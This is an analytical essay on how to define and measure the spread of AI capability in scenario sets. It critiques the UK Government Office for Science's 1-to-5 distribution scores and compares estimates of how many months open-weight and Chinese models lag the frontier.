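# Measuring the Spread of AI Capability in Scenario Sets

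## What capability diffusion means and why scenario sets need a measure of it

Capability diffusion is the extent to which people, companies and governments hold a stated AI capability, or can use it, at a stated date. It affects a government's choice between suppliers of advanced AI and a criminal group's chance of running a powerful model unmonitored. Writers of scenarios about the future of AI refer to it by several names and often describe it with phrases such as "concentrated" or "widely available", which careful readers can interpret quite differently.

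### Scenario sets and their axes

A scenario set is a group of contrasting descriptions of the future in which the same uncertain factors take different values. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the 1950s, when the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military began using it. Royal Dutch Shell introduced it to business in the 1970s.

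Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a fair amount of agreement, despite scholars' long-standing complaints that there was none. A scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. Describing how two scenarios in a set differ requires a variable that has a different value in each.

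A forecaster says what will probably happen, and later events can prove the forecast wrong. The Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government, explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over long periods in which the system changes. Scenario writers set likelihood aside. The same office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope. Planners then test a policy in each scenario to find those in which it fails.

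Scenario builders usually start with a long list of drivers of change. Participants place each driver on a grid according to how much it matters and how predictable its outcome is. The drivers that score high on both importance and unpredictability are the critical uncertainties. The builders turn each one into an axis, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes. In the simplest version, they cross two axes and write one scenario for each of the four quadrants.

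Adding axes makes a scenario set richer but harder to manage, because each axis with two ends doubles the number of combinations. Five such axes give 32 possible futures, and nine give 512. Builders reduce the number by morphological analysis, in which they compare outcomes two at a time and rule out every future containing a pair that could not occur together. Five axes require forty checks (ten pairs of axes, four combinations each). The Government Office for Science used this method and an expert vote to go from 32 combinations to five scenarios. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario project by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with nine yes-or-no parameters and sorted the remaining combinations into roughly ten types.

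A vague axis causes problems in the pairwise check. Suppose one outcome is "AI is widely available" and another is "serious misuse is rare". The two are compatible if wide availability means a monitored chat service, but many experts would reject the pair if it means files that anyone can copy and alter. *Practicing the scenario-axes technique*, an ethnographic study of futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, describes the purpose of axes as aligning divergent views of how the future may unfold. Experts who interpret an endpoint differently will appear aligned while voting on different futures.

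Scenarios can be hard to compare even when they share a unit of measurement. Chermack and colleagues summarise an analysis by Wade and co-authors of public reports from 24 large Australian companies. The companies' climate scenarios varied so widely in their temperature projections, reference data and other parameters that investors could hardly compare one firm with another, which left room for firms to choose scenarios that made them look good. The diffusion of AI capability lacks even a common unit like degrees Celsius.

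### Four questions that define capability diffusion

A statement about diffusion has to specify a capability *c*, a group of actors *A*, a kind of hold *h* that actors can have on the capability, and a date *t*. Diffusion is then a function D(*c*, *A*, *h*, *t*), the number or share of actors in *A* that have hold *h* on *c* at date *t*.

The capability being measured can be defined in absolute terms, such as "able to do what the best systems of 2026 do", or relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. (A developer may have a stronger system in testing than on sale, so a statement about the frontier should also specify whether unreleased systems count.) This choice can determine whether capability appears to be spreading. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens as computing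 power gets cheaper and training methods improve. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it (the paper's "access effect"). Any given budget also buys more performance (the "performance effect"), which the biggest spenders use to stay ahead. An absolute capability can therefore keep spreading while the same few actors remain at the frontier.

A measure of diffusion depends on which kind of actor it counts. Five leading companies in one country count as five when counting companies, but as one when counting countries. Counting individuals or criminal groups gives different totals.

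An actor may be able to build an AI system, run a copy on its own hardware, or only use it through someone else's service. Its options depend largely on whether it can get the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model and change it. The UK's AI Security Institute describes closed-weight models as those whose weights stay private and which outsiders can use only through an interface that the developer controls. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of openness that requires the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

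The kind of hold people have on a model also affects how its capability should be assessed. People who have the weights can train the model further, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. Assessors can judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place.

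"By 2030" may mean that access exists in 2030 or that it began at some point before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, so the two readings are nearly equivalent for open weights. They can differ for a service, because its provider can shut it down before 2030.

The sentence "AI will be widely available by 2030" leaves four questions open. With only two possible answers to each, it could describe sixteen different worlds. Four invented examples show how much these worlds can differ.

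| Capability | Who has it, and how | If a user turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The 2030 frontier | Anyone with a phone, through the services of two companies | Either company can close the account |
| The level of the 2026 frontier | Anyone with suitable hardware, by downloading and running a copy | Nobody can take the copy back |
| Close to the 2030 frontier | One developer in each of thirty countries, able to build it; the public has no access | Each government deals with its own developer |
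| The 2029 frontier | The public, through a service that closed before 2030 began | Access has already ended |

The original sentence could describe any of the four. A ministry planning for cyberattacks would want different policies in the first than in the second, and one worried about dependence on foreign suppliers would care most about the third.

### Neighbouring terms

The word "diffusion" can itself cause confusion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish it from invention, innovation and adoption. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. They use "diffusion" for the wider social process through which adoption rises, which may require changes to organisations, norms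 and laws. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an example of an innovation, and individuals who make simple apps with such tools as examples of early adopters.

Their "diffusion" therefore means the spread of use through society, whereas capability diffusion concerns who could use, run or build a system, whether or not they do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that diffusion takes decades is thus compatible with Pilz and colleagues' description of capabilities diffusing as costs fall. The extent of access and the extent of use can also differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, so access was broad, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

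Market concentration measures how sales are divided among firms. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030 while many capabilities behind the frontier become commodities. A few firms could therefore collect most of the revenue even if nearly everyone has a model good enough for ordinary work.

Ownership can change without affecting diffusion. If a government bought a majority stake in an AI developer but left its services unchanged, no user would gain or lose access to them.

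Openness describes how a developer releases a model, and it does not guarantee that many people can do much with it. A developer might publish the weights of a model so large that only a few dozen organisations own the machines to run it. A free chat service can let hundreds of millions of people use a closed-weight model, though none of them can inspect or alter it.

Proliferation usually refers to the spread of dangerous capabilities, especially to actors who might misuse them. If a hostile intelligence service steals the weights of a frontier model, the number of holders rises only from one to two, so there is serious proliferation with very little diffusion. Machine translation on every phone is wide diffusion with little proliferation. The gap between strong and weak actors is also a poor guide to risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release or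 withhold open weights, calls this gap the "capability moat" and notes that a release can narrow it while increasing total risk, because attackers of every kind gain capability in absolute terms.

### What a good measure has to do

Operationalizing a variable means saying what we would observe for each of its values. Diffusion could be operationalized in many ways, and four tests help to choose among them.

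The measure should track whatever the scenario's conclusions depend on. If a scenario is about the danger of attackers running models that no one can supervise, the number of companies at the frontier is irrelevant, and the capability of the best downloadable model is close to the right measure. Psychologists and AI researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure.

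The measure should also be observable. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' parameter for powerful open-weight models is "yes" once the public can download the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). Anyone who can estimate a model's training compute can check this. But the threshold becomes less useful over time. Pilz and colleagues argue that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given performance, so a dangerous capability could spread through models trained with far less than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP while the parameter remained "no".

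These two requirements conflict here, as they do elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters get clear answers by choosing narrow milestones. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to judge "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the figure has little bearing on AI's effects on the world. For scenario work, losing relevance is probably worse than losing precision, since a planner can still use a rough answer about the right thing to tell which future is approaching.

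A measure must also distinguish the scenarios from one another. The Centre defined quick uptake of AI as more than a billion weekly users, then left it out of the core parameters because it seemed to follow from other factors. That threshold would barely have distinguished the scenarios anyway. ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, so almost any scenario that runs to 2030 would meet it.

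Finally, diffusion should be able to vary without fixing the other axes. The toolkit's glossary asks for axes that are independent of each other, and the Centre chose its core parameters partly for causal independence. Yet its finished set leaves out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The Centre judged the misuse cases more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable; it did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. As a result, readers cannot use the set to explore what open weights would do in a world where defences against misuse held. Strict independence is too much to demand, because cheap and open systems do affect how people use AI. A fairer standard is that a writer can combine either end of the diffusion axis with either end of any other axis and still tell a believable story.

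The candidate measures fall into four families. Lag is the time a stated group of trailing systems or actors takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier reaches it. An actor count is the number of companies, countries or other holders within a capability tier, which is a band of capability with a stated lower bound. Replication cost is what a newcomer must spend at a given date to produce a system with a stated capability. An access regime is the set of rules and technical arrangements that determine who may use, host, inspect or modify a model, and it is a category rather than a quantity.

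## How the UK Government Office for Science scores ownership and access

The Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. In both, it rates capability diffusion with a single score from 1 to 5, where a high score means that advanced AI is widely held. The score draws on all four families of measure.

### How the office built the first set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) grew out of preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office developed the scenarios that year, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from academia, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

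The Government Office for Science used desk research and workshops to identify 27 sub-uncertainties, which it grouped into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It then wrote two extreme outcomes for each. The office concedes that these pairs are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it needed them to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It checked the outcomes in pairs to cut the 32 possible combinations to 13, then chose five diverse and interesting ones with the help of an expert vote. Every finished scenario has a score for each critical uncertainty and a narrative that restores the detail the binary outcomes omit.

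The office left new UK government policies out of the scenarios so that planners could use the scenarios to test policies. The spread of AI in each scenario therefore depends on markets, technology and other governments.

### Controlled access against open access

In the first set, the axis for ownership, access and constraints runs from "controlled access" (a score of 1) to "open access" (a score of 5). A list of conditions describes each end.

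| Condition | Controlled access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | "Mainly big tech owned" | "More smaller start-ups and open source" |
| Where systems run | "centralised & API accessed" | "More decentralisation and local running" |
| Investment per model | Higher | Lower |
| Compute requirements | Higher | Lower |
| Supply of data, chips and algorithms | Constrained | Unconstrained |

(An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.)

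These conditions point in opposite directions in two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and only the large labs can afford what is left. A constrained supply belongs to the "controlled access" end of the scale. But the shortage also pushes open-source developers towards systems that need less computing power, and in the late 2020s they overtake the labs, which need a few weeks to catch up. The scenario has an access score of 5.

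In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes the large technology companies towards narrower systems, which need less computing power. Lower compute requirements are a feature of the "open access" end of the axis. Yet smaller developers still cannot afford to compete, and the large companies offer their systems only through tightly controlled interfaces. The scenario has an access score of 1. Scarce computing capacity can therefore lead to either end of the axis, depending on who adapts to it best.

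AI "Wild West" scores 5 for ownership and access. Its market includes large labs, start-ups and open-source developers in many countries, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scores 1. In this scenario, a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The company keeps the weights private and sells access at a price most people can afford. The same scenario scores 5 for use, so AI can be almost everywhere even when the access score is low.

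AI Disappoints also scores 1, so the first set has no scenario between the extremes. Access is the only one of the five axes with that gap. A planner could use the set to compare a closed world with an open one, but not to explore a moderate spread of capability, which is arguably the most likely kind.

### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science published its replacement on 15 June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It rewrote the evidence and the narratives but kept most of the critical uncertainties. After comments from peer reviewers, it moved the constraints (compute, data and algorithms) to the capability axis because they have "a more direct correlation" with capability. It renamed the rest of their original axis "Distribution and model access". It also separated labour displacement from adoption,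 which brought the number of axes to six.

At the low end of the new axis, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, and closed-weight systems "far outperform open equivalents". High costs and "contained releases" limit what the public can use. At the high end, "many companies and countries compete at the frontier", open-weight and closed-weight systems are "similarly capable", and frontier systems are "affordable and accessible to all".

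Moving the constraints removed the contradiction in the first set's narratives, but the axis still covers four sub-uncertainties:

- Market structure concerns which companies and countries lead. The office's evidence here includes the market for AI chips, where it gives Nvidia a 92% share of graphics processors.
- Access and cost covers paywalls and rising prices. It also covers a rather different matter, whether governments will take control of frontier developers through partnerships or nationalisation.
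- Open against closed weights concerns the gap in capability between the two kinds of model.
- Capital concerns the money needed to compete. The office expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Compute still appears in the distribution narratives. In Augmented Growth, a compute shortage limits access to the most capable systems. In Transformation Economy, only two companies can afford the capital and compute needed to train leading systems.

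The office describes the pairwise elimination and the expert vote only for the original set. For the new set, it revised four of the old scenarios and replaced the fifth, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with Augmented Growth. It incorporated the themes of Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. The table pairs each 2023 scenario with the one the office calls its successor or replacement.

| First set | Access | Second set | Distribution and model access |
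|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | Open Frontier | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | Transformation Economy | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | Take-Off | 2 |

The second set adds scenarios in the middle of the scale, so a planner can now explore partial diffusion. But a rise from 1 to 3 between the sets does not mean the office now expects AI to spread further, because the two axes cover different things.

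The office also warns readers not to treat 1 and 5 as absolute limits, because they mark the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. A 1 for adoption, for example, still means widespread use. The office gives no such example for distribution, and it describes only the two ends of that axis, so readers have to infer what a 2, 3 or 4 means. A 5 also needs interpretation, because the Open Frontier scenario has that score but falls short of frontier systems that are "accessible to all". In that scenario, the gap between open and closed systems has narrowed significantly but not closed. Proprietary systems still drive cutting-edge research, and a shortage of compute limits their use.

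### Several measures under one score

The narratives are more informative than the scores. Separating their contents by type of measure gives the following picture.

| Scenario | Score | Leading developers | Open-weight models | Cost and public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | US narrowly ahead, China gaining | Gap has narrowed | Price competition makes AI widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 5 | Competing US, European and Chinese providers | Gap has narrowed significantly | Affordable |
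| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several US companies | Gap has partly narrowed | Scarce compute limits access to the most capable systems |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two US companies | About 18 months behind the frontier | Affordable for most uses, very expensive for compute-heavy research |
| Take-Off | 2 | One US public-private partnership, with China catching up | Notable developers have stopped releasing them | Public about six months behind the frontier, at fairly low prices |

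The Take-Off scenario specifies who gets access to the best AI systems and when. The leading US companies have consolidated into a partnership with the US government, which at first has sole access. Several months later, it gives limited access to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The public gets access several months after that. The Government Office for Science also puts the public about six months behind the frontier, so each of the two waits can last only about three months. The frontier must include unreleased systems here, because the public could not be behind systems it can already buy.

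The six-month lag in Take-Off and the 18-month lag in Transformation Economy apply to different kinds of systems. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models are 18 months behind, but most users rely on the two companies' leading systems. In Take-Off, the best system available to the public is six months behind. The office gives no figure for open-weight models in that scenario, saying only that they lag further behind than they used to.

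With the measures separated, the order of the two scores looks odd. Take-Off has one controlling partnership where Transformation Economy has two companies. It keeps the public away from the best systems for months, and its notable developers have stopped publishing weights. On each of these points capability is less widely held in Take-Off, yet Take-Off has the higher score. The office does not explain the ranking. One possible reason is that China is close behind in Take-Off, whereas the American and Chinese competitors in Transformation Economy are struggling and some have collapsed. That would make sense if the score mainly reflected how many countries are in contention. But a British hospital manager who wanted to know in which future the hospital could use the best systems would probably get the wrong answer from the scores. (Even in Transformation Economy the answer is not certain,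 since access sometimes depends on a country's political alignment.)

### Two worlds that would both score 3

The first set includes a case that is hard to capture in any combined score. The Government Office for Science describes a security breach at the leading AI company as one of its "wildcards", unlikely events that planners can use as shocks. The breach makes the company's models available to everyone, so anyone with enough skill and resources can run them. Market structure still belongs at the "controlled access" end of the scale because no more companies can build such a model than before, but the huge increase in how many can run one belongs at the "open access" end. A score of 3 would not accurately describe either who owns the technology or how dangerous the breach is.

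The same problem arises without a leak. The ends of the 2026 axis combine three things: how many companies and countries develop frontier systems, how close open models are to closed ones, and how easily the public can get and afford the best systems. The office publishes no rule for combining these parts, so we assume equal weights, score each part from 1 to 5, and take the average. If we count only released systems as the frontier, two invented worlds both score 3.

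In the first scenario, twelve companies in eight countries compete at the frontier (5). They all keep their weights private, and the best downloadable model is two years behind (1). Most firms can afford the leading services, but many households cannot (3).

In the second scenario, two companies in one country develop every frontier system (1). One of them publishes the weights of its best model, so open models are as good as closed ones (5). Only large organisations own machines that can run the model, and everyone else has to pay for a service that many households cannot afford (3).

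A government worried about foreign dependence would prefer the first world, where it can switch between suppliers in eight countries. In the second, it can keep running the published model whatever happens, but it depends on one of two foreign companies for the next one. For the police, the first world has the advantage that a provider can close a criminal's account, although the criminal may try the other eleven. In the second, a criminal group with enough hardware can run a frontier model with no provider monitoring its use.

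A reader can infer a good deal about the three parts from a score of 1 or 5, but very little from a score of 3. Each part has five possible values, so there are 125 combinations. If we round the average to the nearest whole number, 55 of them score 3, while only four score 1 and four score 5.

The Government Office for Science gives both Slow Burn and Augmented Growth a 3 for ownership and access, but the availability of compute differs between them. In Slow Burn, developers compete on price and a lack of compute does not hold back adoption. In Augmented Growth, data centres and energy grids cannot keep up with demand, so organisations have to decide which uses of AI to give up. A department planning its computing budget would need a different plan for each scenario.

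### The discrepancy over Slow Burn

Slow Burn's distribution score of 3 is uncertain. The heading of its distribution narrative gives a 3, as does the PDF edition of the 2026 set, which has the running title *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The Government Office for Science's description of the accompanying chart also puts distribution at around 3. But in Annex C, which compares the new scenarios with the old, the office writes that access has changed "from 1 to 2". It reasons that open-weight systems would probably still be reasonably accessible, given developers' focus on turning models into products and the ease of adapting open weights to specific uses.

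The other five score changes listed in the annex match the narrative headings, so this looks like an isolated error, perhaps a score left over from an earlier draft. The 3 is the safer score to use because it appears in more places and fits a narrative with a narrow US lead, strong price competition and a shrinking gap between open and closed models.

Such a slip is hard to correct because the scale is undefined. If the office had defined a 2 and a 3, a reader could check the narrative against the definitions to see which score is right. A 3 puts Slow Burn level with Augmented Growth, while a 2 puts it level with Take-Off, in which a single partnership decides who may use the best systems.

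### What a broad score gains and loses

The Government Office for Science wrote the scenarios for specialists and non-specialists, and wants them to serve as a common baseline across government. Thirteen government bodies contributed to the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Department for Transport. An official with little time to prepare can understand "distribution is low in this future" without learning how AI models are trained, and can find details in the narrative.

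A broad score also stays useful for longer. The office focused on outcomes in 2030 because advances in particular models could soon be out of date. In the first set, it used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as its benchmark for a powerful open-source model. The office later reported that Chinese open-weight models were close behind the most capable systems by January 2025, so an axis based on GPT-4 would have reached its open end five years early. "Similarly capable" still works as an endpoint because it is relative to the most capable systems at the time.

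Bundling also saves effort. Splitting the distribution axis into three would raise the total from six axes to eight, the number of combinations from 64 to 256, and the number of pairwise checks from 60 to 112. Experts in a workshop might reasonably refuse the extra work. Splitting the axis would also add little if its three parts nearly always moved together. For example, expensive training tends to leave fewer developers, who then have more power over prices.

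The parts of the score don't always move together in the office's own narratives. In Transformation Economy, AI is affordable for most purposes, yet the scenario has the lowest possible score. The importance of a lag also depends on the question being asked. The office cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models match closed ones after about three months, and comments that this lag is still relevant to the race between developers but "almost nothing" for adoption in society. A planner interested in the race should therefore weight the lag differently from one interested in adoption, but a single published score doesn't allow this.

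The strongest objection is that nobody can monitor the score. The office advises users to ask what they would have to measure to know which future they were moving towards. For distribution, they would have to measure several quantities, which could move in opposite directions while the score stayed the same. Words such as "few" and "many" don't give them a threshold. The office could fix much of this without adding any axes by keeping the score as a summary and printing a value for each part beside it. Its narratives already contain many of these values.

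The Department of Health and Social Care's adaptation of the scenarios suggests that users will otherwise supply their own meanings. The Government Office for Science presents this adaptation as a model for others. The department kept the six critical uncertainties but defined access as "infrastructure and capability to deploy AI at scale", together with the dependencies this creates. That is a sensible concern for a health service, but it is a different variable. Open weights are of little use to hospitals without the computers and staff to run them, so a country could have poor access in this sense even in Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy, well-equipped hospitals could have good access through contracts with the two leading companies.

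The department also assumed that AI would be highly capable and chose the three scenarios that fit: Augmented Growth (distribution score 3), Transformation Economy (1) and Take-Off (2). This excluded Open Frontier, the only scenario with a score of 5, because its AI progress is slow. As a result, the department did not test its health policies against a future in which open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, although such models could let hospitals run advanced AI on their own machines.

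## Months behind the frontier

In the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, open-weight models trail the frontier by 18 months in Transformation Economy, and the public trails it by six months in Take-Off. These figures are less precise than they look, because people use "months behind" for several different quantities and a month's lag means a much larger capability gap in some futures than in others.

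### Lag, gap and catch-up time

Let F(*t*) be the highest score any frontier system has reached by date *t*, and O(*t*) the highest score any system in the trailing group has reached by then. The distance between them can mean any of the following.

| Quantity | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backward lag | *t* minus the earliest date at which F reached O(*t*) | How long ago was the frontier where the trailing group is now? |
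| Gap in points | F(*t*) − O(*t*) | How much better is the frontier today? |
| Catch-up time | The earliest date at which O reaches F(*t*), minus *t* | How long will the trailing group take to match today's frontier? |

A simplified example uses only four models from a table of scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro (153.45 points) on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) on 5 March 2026. Both are closed-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 (151.60) on 20 April. On 22 April, open-weight models had a backward lag of 155 days, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and a gap of 6.1 points. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35), and the gap rose to almost 7.8 points while the lag grew by one day.

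As of 23 April, no open-weight model had reached 159.35, so the catch-up time was still unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that only a minimum length for the wait is known. An average that leaves out unfinished waits will usually be too low, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

If the trailing group follows the frontier's path at a fixed delay, the backward lag and the catch-up time are equal, and the gap in points is that delay multiplied by the frontier's rate of progress. These measures diverge when the frontier speeds up or the trailing developers lose access to chips.

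Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. If they slow by more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. Even an agreed number of months would have to refer to the right measure of the lead. A backward lag of seven months doesn't show that a seven-month pause would be safe, because the pause would use up the catch-up time, which is how long Chinese developers need to reach today's best American systems. The catch-up time could be longer or shorter than seven months.

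The lag has a technical advantage over the gap because it depends only on which of two models scores higher, so it stays the same when the scale is stretched or compressed. The gap changes with the scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the average gap of 7 points to the difference between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. In Epoch's May 2026 table, which uses recalculated scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

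### How Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models

Epoch measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single score. Epoch fits a statistical model to the results and scores only systems with results on enough benchmarks. The units have no meaning on their own, but GPT-5's score of 150 is a useful reference point.

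For their May 2026 estimate, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. They then found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days from then to the day in question.

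To define "significantly better", they drew random samples from the benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every score from each sample. An open-weight model counts as catching up with an earlier frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six months if they had required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher.

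The 5% rule is very lenient toward the trailing model, which still counts as a match if it loses in 94% of the samples. The rule also tends to shorten the lag when the scores are noisy, because an uncertain score is harder to tell apart from a better one. The six-month figure is closer to the definition in the table above and fits the gap in points better. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and has reported that the frontier has advanced by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, 8 points take a little over six months to cover.

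Emberson had used a different average in October 2025. He plotted the best open-weight scores and the best overall scores over time as two lines, and measured how many months the open-weight line lagged at each score that both lines covered. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch AI reported as "around 3 months". It varied considerably, and disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

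Epoch describes the newer lag as slightly larger, but the new estimate of four months lies well inside the older estimate's interval, and the method changed between the two. The two estimates are therefore only weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Both are much shorter than the lag of about a year that Epoch reported in November 2024, in a study that used individual benchmarks and training compute rather than the ECI.

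A lag averaged over days also differs from the lag of a single model on its release day. Between releases, the trailing group's best score doesn't change, so its lag grows by a day every day. If open-weight developers released a model every three months, each three months behind on its first day, the lag would climb from three months to six before every new release and would average four and a half months.

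### Later and rival estimates

As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, had no newer estimate for general capability. Other people have made their own estimates.

*How far behind are open models* (Håvard Tveit Ihle et al., 2026) collects about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. It divides each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The paper assigns each lag to the date when the open model passed the step, so that steps no open model has passed yet don't distort the comparison with earlier years.

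The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own suite of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the backward-lag formula to another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

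| Estimate | Open-weight models covered | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | Best available | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Ihle and co-authors | First to pass each step | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
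| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier range from three to ten months for 2026 alone. That range is wide enough to matter for a scenario, and most of it probably comes from the choice of tests, the treatment of near-ties, and whether the estimate uses one model or the best of a group. A scenario that says "open models are six months behind" should therefore state how the lag was measured.

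The choice of model matters because O(*t*) is a maximum, so a single developer can determine the lag for all open-weight models. Raschka's estimates from the same day put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If the leading open-weight developer stopped publishing its weights, the lag would soon start to depend on the second-best developer's models.

There are also reasons to expect the lag to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla of three to six months. It suggests that the lag could reach nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and American developers have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

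### China's lag behind the United States

The same formula works for countries. Epoch AI took the best American model as the frontier and the best Chinese model as the trailing group, and repeated the calculation for each day it had scores for both. It counted two models as equal if their scores were within one ECI point. Since 2023, the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, with a mean of 7. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which China matched in May 2024.

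Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the leading American ones are closed, so Epoch notes that the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are very similar. When Ihle and his co-authors repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models, the results for the period since July 2024 hardly changed. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer because American open models such as Llama were ahead of the Chinese ones. This helps explain why Epoch's average lag since 2023 is longer for China than for open-weight models, although the different rules for ties also contribute.

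Scenario writers therefore can't use present data to separate an axis for openness from an axis for Chinese competition. The two would become distinguishable if Chinese developers closed their models, or if an American developer published the weights of a frontier system.

Epoch's comparison also contains an example of censoring. When Epoch published it, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. In the later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.22 and o3 scores 147.27, so Chinese models took at most a little over nine months to surpass o3. If a score within one point counts as a match, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched o3 on 1 December 2025, after seven and a half months.

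### What a month is worth

We can't tell how much better the frontier is from a lag in months unless we also know the rate of progress. A four-month lag is a gap of 5 ECI points if progress is 15 points a year, but less than 2 points if progress is 5 points a year.

The length of task a model can handle is easier to picture than points. The research group METR measures this length as the time a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it doubles about every four months for software engineering. If it doubles every *d* months, frontier models can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times as long as models *L* months behind can.

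| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 18 months | 23 | 6 | 2.8 |

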